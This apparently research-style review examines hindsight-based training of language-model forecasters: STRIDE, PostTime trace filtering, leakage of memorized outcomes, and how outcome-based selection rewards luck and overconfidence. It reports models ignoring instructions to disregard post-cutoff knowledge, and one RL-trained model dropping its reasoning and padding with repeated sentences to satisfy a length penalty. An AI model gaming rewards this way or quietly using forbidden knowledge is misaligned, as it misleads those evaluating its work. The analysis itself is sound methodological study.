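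Ahamed and colleagues report that these traces raised the share of forecasts that beat the naive forecast from 40.2% to 56.6%, averaged over ten datasets, and conclude that the reasoning is "causally effective". But 56.6% is also the average share of examples for which the procedure found a trace good enough to keep. On solar power, for example, it found one for 193 of 274 examples (70.4%), exactly the success rate they report for that dataset. The comparison therefore seems to be between forecasting directly and choosing the best of several attempts with help from the outcome, which a forecaster could not do before the outcome was known.

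The group also tested models that had to write their own reasoning from the history alone. It measured error with MASE, which is the mean absolute error divided by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast over the history. Writing out its reasoning lowered Gemini-3-Pro's error on solar power from 1.037 to 0.834. On Amazon share data, reasoning raised the error from 0.715 to 1.114 in the group's example. The group calls this "narrative bias", meaning that the model invents a causal story and its forecast gets worse.

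The reference explanations can have the same fault. In one example from mid-2019, a language model acting as judge marked down a forecast of Amazon's share price for ignoring a meeting of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee and San Francisco's ban on e-cigarettes. The judge described these events as the main drivers of the price in the reference explanation. The meeting could well have moved Amazon's shares, but it is hard to see how the ban could have.

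### STRIDE

That example comes from the paper on STRIDE, a forecasting system that Ahamed and colleagues trained on about 275,000 such explanations. STRIDE's teacher, Gemini-3.1-Pro, has access to the future values as well as the events. The student is Gemma-3-4B, the same model as in PostTime, but here it does not write the forecast. At test time, the system works like this:

1. A large language model, normally Gemini-3.1-Pro, drafts a forecasting plan from the history alone.
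2. The student reads the history and the draft. STRIDE averages the student's internal states over this prompt into a single vector.
3. A trained layer converts the vector into a form that a numerical model, such as Chronos-2, can take as input. The numerical model combines it with the history and produces the forecast.
4. The student separately writes a rationale for people to read.

The vector comes from the prompt, so the rationale in step 4 does not affect the forecast it accompanies. Hindsight can influence the forecast only by changing the student's weights during training, when the student learns to reproduce the teacher's explanations. The quantile loss on the numerical forecasts also adjusts the student at the same time.

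On GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks, adding STRIDE to Chronos-2 lowered MASE by about 3%, from 0.698 to 0.674. The gains were larger on TFRBench, where average MASE fell from 0.765 to 0.615 on datasets similar to the training data and from 0.778 to 0.724 on the others.

To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, the group trained a version that paired each series with an explanation of a different series. In another version, they replaced the student's internal states with a vector for a generic description of the dataset, such as its domain and sampling frequency. The table compares the MASE of these versions with that of Chronos-2 fine-tuned on numbers only.

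| Dataset | Numbers only | Generic description | Shuffled explanations | Matched explanations (STRIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0.996 | 1.270 | 0.985 | 0.315 |
| Cloud computing | 0.523 | 0.506 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| Air quality | 1.045 | 1.093 | 0.832 | 0.721 |
| US births | 0.631 | 0.525 | 0.834 | 0.627 |
| Sales | 0.743 | 0.765 | 0.816 | 0.738 |

Matched explanations always did better than shuffled ones, but the difference varied widely. On solar power, the correct pairing accounted for almost all of the gain. On cloud computing, it made almost no difference, and on air quality, shuffled explanations gave about two thirds of the improvement over using numbers only. On births and sales, STRIDE barely improved on using numbers only, and the generic description gave the best result for births. Apart from solar power, these results give only moderate support to the group's view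 that the gains require correctly paired reasoning.

STRIDE has no forecast-time control either, although the group could again have built one. The large model had drafted a plan from the history alone for every training example, and the group could have trained a second student to reproduce those drafts. They also don't report results without the draft in the prompt, or with training on the numerical loss alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from Gemini-3.1-Pro's forecast-time reasoning, which reaches the numerical model through the student. Some of the test data is years old, so the large model may have seen it in training.

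### Why a numerical loss limits the damage

Ahamed and colleagues explain STRIDE's gains by supposing that the future could follow one of several paths and that the reasoning identifies the right one. If path i has probability πᵢ and mean μᵢ, the overall mean is μ̄ and outcomes vary around each path with variance σ², then the total variance is

σ² + Σ πᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

The second term would disappear if the student could identify the right path, but it cannot, because that path depends on later events. Ahamed and colleagues accept that the student may identify the wrong path and rely on the numerical loss to correct for this.

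The earlier gasoline example shows how such a correction can work. The price will be $1.90 or $2.10 with equal probability, and the student's internal states point to the right price with probability r. A language model that writes the price its story points to is 20 cents off whenever the story is wrong, so its expected squared error is 400(1 − r) square cents. A numerical model that minimises squared error instead learns how far to trust the signal. Its best forecast moves from $2.00 towards the indicated price by 10(2r − 1) cents, and its expected squared error is

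100[1 − (2r − 1)²]

| Probability that the signal is right | Error when copying the story | Error when weighting the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 70% | 120 | 84 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 |

If the signal is worthless, the numerical model learns to ignore it and forecasts $2.00. Copying the story beats a constant forecast of $2.00 only if the story is right more than 75% of the time. STRIDE uses quantile loss rather than squared error, but this also trains the numerical model to rely less on an uninformative signal. An overstated hindsight rationale can therefore do less damage than it would in a system where the student writes the numbers.

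The signal still has to contain something useful. STRIDE's example rationale for New York taxi trips describes separate weekday and weekend patterns and a dip around 4 p.m., when drivers change shifts. A student can recognise such patterns in the history, even if its teacher found them in the future values, so they fit Robert and Qader's rule that privileged information is safe when the student can reconstruct it. STRIDE lowered MASE on this dataset from 0.790 to 0.555.

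Share prices depend more on future news. On Apple shares, STRIDE raised MASE from 0.936 to 0.973. On Amazon shares, it improved on Chronos-2 but did worse than TimesFM-2.5. The group's explanation is that the student has no access to news, so it predicts calm markets and makes the numerical model less responsive to shocks.

### Temporal Hindsight Learning

Henrik Westerberg's Temporal Hindsight Learning uses a teacher model whose training data includes the outcomes. According to the model card for emergent-wisdom's *thl-llama-3.3-70b-lora*, the student is Llama-3.3-70B, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. The teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, has a cutoff of January 2025 and wrote 505 "ideal prediction" traces about 106 world events of 2024. The test used five prompts about each of 15 events from February to May 2025, after both models' cutoffs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers.

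The student scored significantly higher than the untrained Llama model (p < 0.001) and about the same as its teacher (p = 0.97). This is encouraging for so few traces, but the evidence is thin. The five prompts about each event are not independent, and there are too few events to conclude from the lack of a significant difference that the student is as good as its teacher. The model card doesn't report the median scores or a measure based on what happened, such as the Brier score. The student may also have learned from the traces a format that the judge scored higher, or facts about 2024 that helped with questions about 2025. Training another student on traces that a teacher wrote without access to the outcomes would have helped separate these explanations, but emergent-wisdom reports no such control.

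Reading the traces would not show how much the teacher relied on knowing the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models that had to pretend not to know an outcome with models that did not know it. The difference was largest for models trained to reason at length, although their traces looked the cleanest. A forecast also has no single correct argument to check a trace against.

### A case where hindsight traces did better

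The closest thing to a forecast-time control is a study of a different kind of forecasting, in which the hindsight traces did better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. They presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

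One student model learned from 170 training pairs containing explanations, taken from published papers, of why one method had beaten another. A second learned from 1,369 pairs containing reasoning that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the result, filtered to keep only the traces that picked the winner. The first student scored 37.5% and the second 25.5%. The untrained model scored 25.3% when it reasoned before answering.

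The comparison is imperfect because the two sets differ in size and in who wrote the reasoning, and the first set contains only pairs of ideas that appeared in the same paper. But the researchers who wrote those explanations had usually run the experiments and may have learned something general about why a method works, which a student can apply to a new pair of ideas. An explanation of why gasoline prices fell in one two-week period is less likely to apply to other cases. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), which trains models on ideas worked out from known solutions, also cautions that such ideas may not be suitable targets for a model that must predict them from the problem alone.

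Fine-tuning on only the winner's name, without reasoning, reached 77.1%, far better than fine-tuning on either set of traces. The target is a single label, and the two methods probably determine a benchmark result much more fully than August's news determines September's gasoline price.

Reinforcement learning later raised the two students to 71.4% and 68.9%. On ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the student that started from the papers' explanations kept a larger lead, 48.4% to 41.1%. Mule and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning but neither set of traces, and it scored 72.7%. It stopped writing any reasoning during training. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer. The warm-up traces helped keep the later reasoning coherent, but the model did not need coherent reasoning to choose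 the winner.

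## Writing traces before the outcome is known and filtering them afterwards

The PostTime recipe gives the teacher the same prompt the student will receive and uses the outcome only afterwards, to filter the teacher's traces.

### The filtering recipe

Liu and colleagues process each training example as follows:

1. TimesFM-2.5 produces a base forecast from the history.
2. The teacher, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, reads the history, the context and the base forecast. It writes five independent traces, each ending in a forecast.
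3. A program compares each forecast with the outcome. A trace counts as effective if its forecast has a smaller mean absolute error than the base forecast.
4. The program keeps the effective traces with the smallest errors, up to a maximum of three.
5. If no trace is effective, the program adds one fallback example. Its forecast is the base forecast, and its trace states that the context does not justify a change.

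The table below applies these steps to gasoline prices, using invented numbers and a forecast of three days instead of 12. The base forecast is $2.10 for each day. The actual prices turn out to be $2.06, $2.02 and $1.98, so the base forecast is off by 8 cents on average.

| Main argument of the trace | Forecast ($) | Average error (cents) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driving season is ending | 2.08, 2.05, 2.02 | 3 | Kept |
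| Crude oil has drifted lower since July | 2.07, 2.07, 2.07 | 5 | Kept |
| Holiday travel supports prices, but only briefly | 2.12, 2.08, 2.04 | 6 | Kept |
| The news is mostly in the price already | 2.09, 2.09, 2.09 | 7 | Effective, but only fourth best |
| OPEC+ cuts are holding supply down | 2.13, 2.13, 2.13 | 11 | Rejected |

The student trains on the three kept traces as separate examples with the same prompt.

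The same five traces would have produced different training data if prices had moved differently. If gasoline had risen to $2.14, $2.16 and $2.18, only the OPEC+ trace would have passed. If it had stayed at $2.10, no revision could have beaten the base forecast, and the student would have received a fallback example. Chance therefore has some influence on which arguments the student is trained on.

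The group obtained 10,073 training rows from 4,587 examples. Of these rows, 8,798 are effective traces from 3,312 examples, and the other 1,275 are fallback examples. Every row has the same weight in training, so fallback examples make up 13% of the training signal although they are 28% of the original examples. Responses average about 450 tokens.

A trace passes the test in step 3 only if its forecast has a lower error than the base forecast. A trace that leaves the base forecast unchanged has the same error, so it fails, even if leaving the forecast alone was the wise choice. The student's filtered training data therefore contains unchanged forecasts only in fallback examples.

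Fallback examples are also the only part of the recipe where the outcome determines the content of a trace. Even if all five of the teacher's traces contained good reasons to revise the forecast, the student is trained to write that the context does not support a revision. This is a mild form of hindsight, because the example reveals that the teacher's revisions failed but does not reveal what the price did or invent a cause for it.

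### Easy, ambiguous and hopeless cases

Developers often train only on examples that a teacher model handles reliably. To see what this practice would discard, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the teacher's five traces for each test-set window were effective.

| Effective traces out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of windows | 29.2% | 9.9% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 35.1% |

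About 53% of the traces were effective. If each trace had succeeded or failed independently with that probability, all five would have failed in only 2% of windows and succeeded in only 4%. The group interprets five successes as a sign that the context gave a clear signal, and no successes as a sign that the forecast was best left unchanged. But the five traces may also have succeeded or failed together because they tended to move the forecast in the same direction.

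The group then trained students on different selections of these examples. The next table gives percentiles of nMSE on the familiar series. A 99th percentile of 3.704 means that one window in a hundred had a higher nMSE.

| Training examples | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only (four or five effective traces) | 0.576 | 1.292 | 3.704 |
| All with at least one effective trace | 0.558 | 1.229 | 1.808 |
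| All, with fallback examples | 0.525 | 1.187 | 1.742 |
| Base forecast, unrevised | 0.600 | 1.303 | 2.616 |

The student trained only on easy examples did better than the base forecast on typical windows, but its worst misses were considerably worse. It had seen only situations where changing the forecast nearly always improved it. Adding the ambiguous examples fixed most of the problem, cutting the 99th percentile from 3.704 to 1.808. Adding fallback examples reduced it only a little further, but also lowered the median and the average nMSE, the latter from 0.665 to 0.650.

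The easy-only set also had fewer rows than the set with the ambiguous examples, about a quarter fewer if the training examples were distributed like the test windows. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more training data.

After training on the full set, the student left the base forecast unchanged in 22.9% of windows for familiar series and 23.1% for unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues examined the unchanged windows for the version of the model also trained with reinforcement learning. The nearest event in the context was typically 21 days from the start of the forecast, compared with 15 days when the model revised the forecast. The histories were also smoother, with consecutive values differing by 0.7% of the series' level on average, compared with 1.3%. Leaving a forecast alone is sensible when there is little recent news and the series is calm, but judging whether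 the model was right to do so would require knowing whether revisions would have made those forecasts worse, which the group does not report.

### How much the filter adds

The group also varied how it chose among the five traces, this time without fallback examples.

| Traces used for training | nMAE | nMSE | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effective trace | 0.781 | 0.716 | 12.4 |
| Three of the five at random | 0.767 | 0.684 | 53.6 |
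| Best three effective traces | 0.761 | 0.665 | 32.6 |
| All effective traces | 0.758 | 0.665 | 47.2 |
| None (base forecast, unrevised) | 0.788 | 0.729 | – |

The random traces were not filtered, and if the training period resembled the test period, nearly half of them had failed to improve on the base forecast. Yet the student trained on them beat the base forecast by 0.045 on nMSE, 70% of the margin achieved by training on the best three traces. Measured from the untrained student's nMSE of 0.878, the random traces produced about nine tenths of the improvement that the best three did. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the teacher write several traces without seeing the outcome, and checking them against the outcome added less.

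The student trained on all the effective traces had a lower nMSE than the one trained on random traces (0.665 compared with 0.684), although it had less text to learn from. Keeping only the best three traces cut the tokens by another 31% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Training on three effective traces per example instead of one lowered nMSE by 0.051, more than twice the reduction from replacing random traces with the best three. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to variety, but the student with three traces also trained on more than twice as much text. They did not train a student for longer on single traces, or on three rewordings of the same argument, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

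The random-trace student also did far better than its teacher. As an untrained reviser, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had an nMAE of 0.820 and an nMSE of 2.966 on the familiar series, worse than the base forecast on both measures. A few very large errors probably inflate the teacher's averages, and a student trained on thousands of traces is unlikely to reproduce such rare errors. The group credits its selection of effective traces for students that outperform their teachers, but this student outperformed its teacher without any selection.

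The improvement from 0.665 to 0.650 in the last step of the recipe may not be due to fallback examples alone, because the prompts may also have changed between the two experiments. The final training set has 62.5 million tokens, or about 6,200 per row, while the best three effective traces in the comparison above have about 3,700 per row. Adding short fallback examples can't account for that difference.

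### Another teacher and another student

Liu and colleagues repeated the full filtering recipe with Gemini-3-Flash as the teacher and then with Qwen3-4B as the student. The results below are from supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Student | Teacher | nMAE, familiar series | nMSE, familiar series | nMAE, unfamiliar series | nMSE, unfamiliar series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.739 | 0.650 | 0.772 | 0.623 |
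| Gemma-3-4B | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.760 | 0.695 | 0.746 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.760 | 0.739 | 0.766 | 0.634 |
| Base forecast | – | 0.788 | 0.729 | 0.777 | 0.673 |

The students beat the base forecast in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is Qwen3-4B's nMSE on familiar series, but its nMSE before training was 1.400, much worse than Gemma-3-4B's. Some of the margins are tiny, such as 0.671 against 0.673 for the student of Gemini-3-Flash.

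A teacher apparently doesn't have to revise forecasts well to write useful traces. Gemini-3-Flash's own revisions on the familiar series had more than twice the nMSE of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's, but the student trained on its traces still beat the base forecast.

However, both teachers may have remembered outcomes from the training period, and swapping one for the other could not reveal this.

### Outcomes in the teacher's memory

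Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3-Flash. The teachers' training data therefore covers almost the whole PostTime training period.

Removing the outcome from the prompt does not remove it from the model's weights, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stores a lot of facts for a cheap model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), it scored 43.3% on SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of such facts, compared with 9.5% for GPT-5 mini and 5.5% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

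Language models memorize some economic figures. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for values of economic series on particular dates. For some dates before its October 2023 cutoff, the model gave the exact closing level of the S&P 500 share index, and it gave unemployment rates to within a tenth of a percentage point. It showed no such recall for dates after the cutoff. For individual shares, recall was better for prominent companies and recent periods. If the same pattern holds for the PostTime series, a teacher is more likely to have memorized the price of gold or Brent crude than the price of indium or the number of searches for beekeeping.

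A remembered outcome can influence a trace even if the teacher recalls it only faintly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe this with a simple model. Let h be the forecast the teacher would make honestly, y the outcome and w the strength of recall, between 0 and 1. The teacher's forecast is then

(1 − w)h + wy

Its distance from the outcome is 1 − w times the honest forecast's, so its squared error is (1 − w)² times as large. The squared error falls by 75% when w is 0.5 and by 51% when w is 0.3.

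The PostTime filter uses absolute error, so weak recall of the outcome is enough to get a poor trace through it. In the invented gasoline example, a teacher that revised the forecast up to $2.11 would be off by 9 cents on average, and the program would reject its trace. If recall pulled that forecast 15% of the way towards the recorded prices, the error would be 7.65 cents and the trace would pass. The trace would then justify a forecast that the teacher reached partly from memory, so it would be a hindsight rationale even though the prompt didn't include the outcome.

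Zhang and Stadie also tested the effect directly by training two copies of an open model from Alibaba on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removing the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document that stated the outcome lowered the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and 64 such documents lowered it by 0.063. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

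The student trained on random traces beat the base forecast without a filter, but that result is also harder to interpret because the teacher may have remembered some of the outcomes.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Telling the teacher to use only information from before the forecast date is not a reliable solution. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, by Ding and colleagues, measured how much such an instruction helps, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before all the models' knowledge cutoffs, and 276 had resolved after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups.

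Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap in Brier score. It worked best for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

The older questions do not seem to have been easier in general. Human forecasters on Metaculus had similar Brier scores on the older questions (0.232) and the newer ones (0.243). The researchers also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two had similar scores on questions that neither could have known the answers to.

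Some traces explicitly violated the instruction. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a 100% probability and cited Turkish and Hungarian parliamentary ratifications that came after the stated cutoff. But an audit found no references to events after the cutoff in more than 98% of the traces, and the gap remained.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that this kind of instruction had even less effect with economic data. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those between then and its real training cutoff, but only 40% of those after the real cutoff. They also argue that a lower score under the instruction would not have proved that it worked, because the model might only have been imitating a worse forecaster.

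Hiding names and dates is not a reliable solution either. In one case, GPT-4o identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from an earnings call transcript with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. *MemTrial* (2026) tested language models as investment advisers and gave GPT-4.1-mini no dates. Before the model's knowledge cutoff, its portfolios still beat an equal split of the money by 0.13 percentage points per month, but afterwards they trailed it by 0.10 points.

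### How much memory mattered in PostTime

None of this establishes that the PostTime teacher used remembered outcomes. The best evidence that it didn't is that it beat the base forecast about as often in the training period as in the test period. However, Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing scores before and after a cutoff cannot by itself measure leakage. For example, if the news in 2025 was more informative about prices than the news in the previous two years, that could have offset an advantage from memory.

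A model's background knowledge goes out of date after its training cutoff, so it can do better on earlier questions without having seen their answers. On questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs, four of five leading models did significantly better on the older half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. The gap that remained in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* after the instruction was about 0.07, so part of it may reflect fresher background knowledge rather than remembered answers. Fresher knowledge may also explain part of the difference between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, because the model with the later cutoff had more information about the months leading up to each question.

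Zhang and Stadie therefore looked for a jump in error at each model's cutoff, because background knowledge should fade gradually, while remembered outcomes should stop abruptly. On forecasting questions, they found a clear jump only for GPT-5.5, although their tests could have missed smaller effects in other models.

A model can also know a period well without using that knowledge in its forecasts. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), gpt-6-luna named the exact month of undated snapshots of the economy 81% of the time. The researchers reasoned that forecasts drawn from memory would repeat the errors in that memory, but found no significant sign of this.

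Liu and colleagues could run a similar test on their teacher. They could ask it for the price of gasoline on a given date, without any history or context, and compare the errors in its answers with those in its traces. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes the simpler test of asking a model only whether a value went up or down, then checking whether its forecasts are more informative in the cases it is more likely to remember. On the PostTime data, such a test could show whether the filter is more likely to keep traces for cases the teacher remembers.

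*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a way to repair traces that contain knowledge from after the forecast date. Its system checks each claim in a trace against that date and has the model rewrite the trace using only the claims that pass. This should catch errors like the NATO answer, but it probably won't catch a biased choice among facts that were public at the time.

The most reliable solution is to use a teacher whose knowledge ends before the training examples begin. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) follows this rule when testing forecasters, and notes that larger models are at greater risk because they remember more. Published cutoffs are approximate, as *OracleProto* (2026) points out, and a model's knowledge can end at different times for different topics, so a developer should leave a margin of a few months after the published cutoff.

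The PostTime dataset ends in 2025, so this rule would have left the group with less than a year of data for training and testing combined. By December 2026, 22 months had passed since the end of the teacher's training period. A developer could now have the same teacher write traces about events from spring 2025 onwards, train a student on them, and test the student on the most recent months.

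## How selection by a single outcome rewards luck

A teacher with no memory of the outcome can still write a poor trace that passes the filter, because prices may happen to move as the trace predicted. Some ways of selecting traces also push the student towards overconfident forecasts.

### Passing the test by chance

Suppose the context contains nothing useful, so each revision has a 50% chance of beating the base forecast. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The developer would have a training example for almost every forecast window, but none of the arguments would be worth learning because the forecasts would have beaten the base forecast by luck.

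A single success is also weak evidence that a trace's reasoning is sound. Suppose half of a teacher's traces use sound arguments and beat the base forecast 60% of the time, while the other half use worthless arguments and beat it 50% of the time. Keeping only the traces that beat the base forecast raises the share with sound arguments from 50% to just 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%.

PostTime's five traces per window were far from independent. At least one beat the base forecast in 71% of test windows, compared with the 97% expected if the traces were independent. All five beat it in 35%. The counts Liu and colleagues published imply a correlation of 0.65 between traces for the same window. A trace succeeded 84% of the time when another trace for that window succeeded, but only 19% of the time when another failed.

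Five successes out of five don't necessarily mean the context was clear, because the teacher may have made the same guess five times. Suppose all five traces cite the OPEC+ cuts and raise the gasoline forecast by one or two cents. If prices come in more than a cent above the base forecast, all five pass, and if prices come in below it, all five fail. Five successes are then little better evidence of a clear context than one. This may partly explain why the student trained only on windows with four or five successes had the worst large misses.

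Still, the teacher was probably not just guessing, because PostTime's traces succeeded 53% of the time. Pure guesses around an unbiased base forecast should succeed less than half the time, since a revision in the wrong direction always fails and one in the right direction fails if it goes too far.

### Keeping the best of several forecasts

Selection can also shift the forecasts themselves. Take events with a true probability of 0.7 and a teacher whose forecasts average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The developer collects five independent forecasts for each event and keeps the one closest to the outcome. If the event happens, that is the highest of the five. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the centre, at about 0.82. If the event does not happen, the developer keeps the lowest, at about 0.58. The average kept forecast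 is

0.7 × 0.816 + 0.3 × 0.584 = 0.746

A student that imitates these forecasts learns to assign an average probability of 75% to events that happen 70% of the time. The size of the shift depends on how many forecasts the developer collects and how many the developer keeps.

| Forecasts kept | Average if the event happens | Average if it does not | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
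| Best three of five | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Best one of five | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Best one of sixteen | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

On the events used to select them, the best-of-five forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.130, better than the 0.210 that a forecaster who knew the true probability would expect. On new events, a student that reproduced them would score 0.228, slightly worse than the 0.220 of the teacher's unselected forecasts.

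Averaging many of the student's forecasts would remove the random variation but leave the shift. If the developer used the student as the next teacher, and its forecasts varied as much as before, each round would raise the average forecast by almost five points, and it would be about 84% after three rounds. TRICE's rule for replacing traces avoids this problem by accepting traces in proportion to the probability they gave the actual outcome, instead of keeping only those closest to it.

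Forecasting tournaments have the same difficulty. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants who each gave probabilities for 100 events. Their typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The most accurate contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so received nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the right direction repeatedly. The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect and on everyone's errors being independent. When Aldous made even the best contestants inaccurate, they became the most likely winners, though by a smaller margin than one might expect.

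### Ranking forecasts by closeness to the outcome

Another method is to compare two forecasts and prefer the one closer to the outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, and one trace says 0.6 while another says 0.9. The event happens 60% of the time, and each time it does, 0.9 is closer. The overconfident forecast therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, but its expected Brier score is worse:

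- For 0.9, it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.
- For 0.6, it is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

When a forecast of 0.9 beats one of 0.6, its score is better by 0.15, and when it loses, its score is worse by 0.45. A ranking records only which forecast won, not by how much. Even a forecast of 1.0 would beat 0.6 in 60% of comparisons.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it encourages honest forecasts only if the reward depends on the size of the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that a weather forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score and not depend on passing a threshold. PostTime's test of whether a trace beats the base forecast is such a threshold, although it applies to price forecasts, not probabilities.

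*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) studies contests in which only the best score wins a prize. In its example, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and a rival reports 0.9. If the first forecaster reports 0.8, they win only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 0.9 raises that chance of winning to 80%. The paper proves that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty the single best strategy. Keeping only the reasoning traces whose forecasts came closest to the outcome has a similar effect on a language model, even if the model does not plan such a strategy.

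### Selection against a human crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early system for forecasting events, using yes-or-no questions from five forecasting websites. For each question and forecast date, they generated 16 traces by combining two sets of news articles, four prompts and two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They kept a trace for training if its forecast had a lower Brier score than the combined forecast of the website's users.

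The researchers recognised that this could make the model overconfident. If the crowd's forecast of 60% is correct, any trace with a higher forecast will score better than the crowd's 60% of the time, however extreme it is. They therefore discarded any trace whose forecast differed from the crowd's by more than 15 points. They also replaced the forecast at the end of each remaining trace with its average with the crowd's, so no training target was more than 7.5 points from the crowd's forecast.

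These limits greatly reduce the shift. Suppose the crowd's forecast of 60% is correct and the traces' forecasts are spread evenly within 15 points of it. The average target is then 63.75% if the event happens and 56.25% if it does not, which gives 60.75% overall.

Of 73,632 traces, 13,253 passed, and Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. The full system, which averaged forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one that had not been fine-tuned, had a Brier score of 0.179 on 914 later questions. Without the fine-tuned model it scored 0.186, and the crowd scored 0.149. The system was well calibrated, and on the validation questions most of its remaining calibration error came from underconfidence. The group did not test a version without the limits, so we don't know how much overconfidence the limits prevented.

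### Training on ranked pairs

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) used the model's own forecasts instead of the crowd's. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, read news summaries and wrote two traces with different forecasts for each of 9,427 questions. The researchers then ranked higher the trace whose forecast was closer to the outcome. For example, if an event did not happen, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%.

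They then trained each model on its own pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike supervised fine-tuning on selected traces, DPO also uses the rejected ones.

As a control, the group trained a second copy of each model on the same pairs with the rankings randomized. The table gives Brier scores on 2,300 questions that resolved at least ten days after the last training question.

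| Model | Before training | Random ranking | Ranking by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

Ranking by outcome lowered the scores by 7% to 10% compared with the untrained models, to about the level of the much larger GPT-4o (0.196). For both models, the difference between the outcome-trained version and the random-ranking copy was statistically significant. The copies read the same news and trained on the same traces, so neither exposure to that material nor practice with the format can explain the difference. For Phi-4, random ranking alone produced a third of the improvement. Turtel and colleagues suspect this gain came from the news, because Phi-4's own knowledge was older.

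The control shows that the outcomes carried useful information, but not that the models learned to reason better. A model could also improve by making all its forecasts bolder, or by learning that most questions on a website resolve to "no". Both improvements depend on real outcomes, so they would disappear under random ranking. A useful further control would be to fit a simple correction to the training outcomes and apply it to the untrained model's forecasts. If the corrected forecasts scored as well as the trained model's, the gain could be explained without better reasoning.

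The models became bolder after training. The share of DeepSeek-R1's forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 (within about 22 percentage points of the outcome) rose from 23% to 33%. The share with a score above 0.5 (off by more than about 70 points) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4 changed in the same way. The untrained models were probably too cautious on these questions, so bolder forecasts helped on average. If the models had already been well calibrated, becoming bolder could have made their forecasts worse.

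Turtel and colleagues note that the Brier score penalises large errors more heavily, which discourages overconfidence. But their training used only the ranking of the two forecasts, so the size of an error had no effect.

In theory, the push can be very strong. Suppose a model gives only the forecasts 0.6 and 0.9, equally often, for events with a true probability of 0.6. The 0.9 response wins 1.5 times as often as it loses. DPO's loss is then lowest when 0.9 is 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as 0.6, where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. The group set β to 0.1, which would make 0.9 about 58 times as likely. Their model's accuracy levelled off after four or five passes through the data, so the actual shift was probably much smaller.

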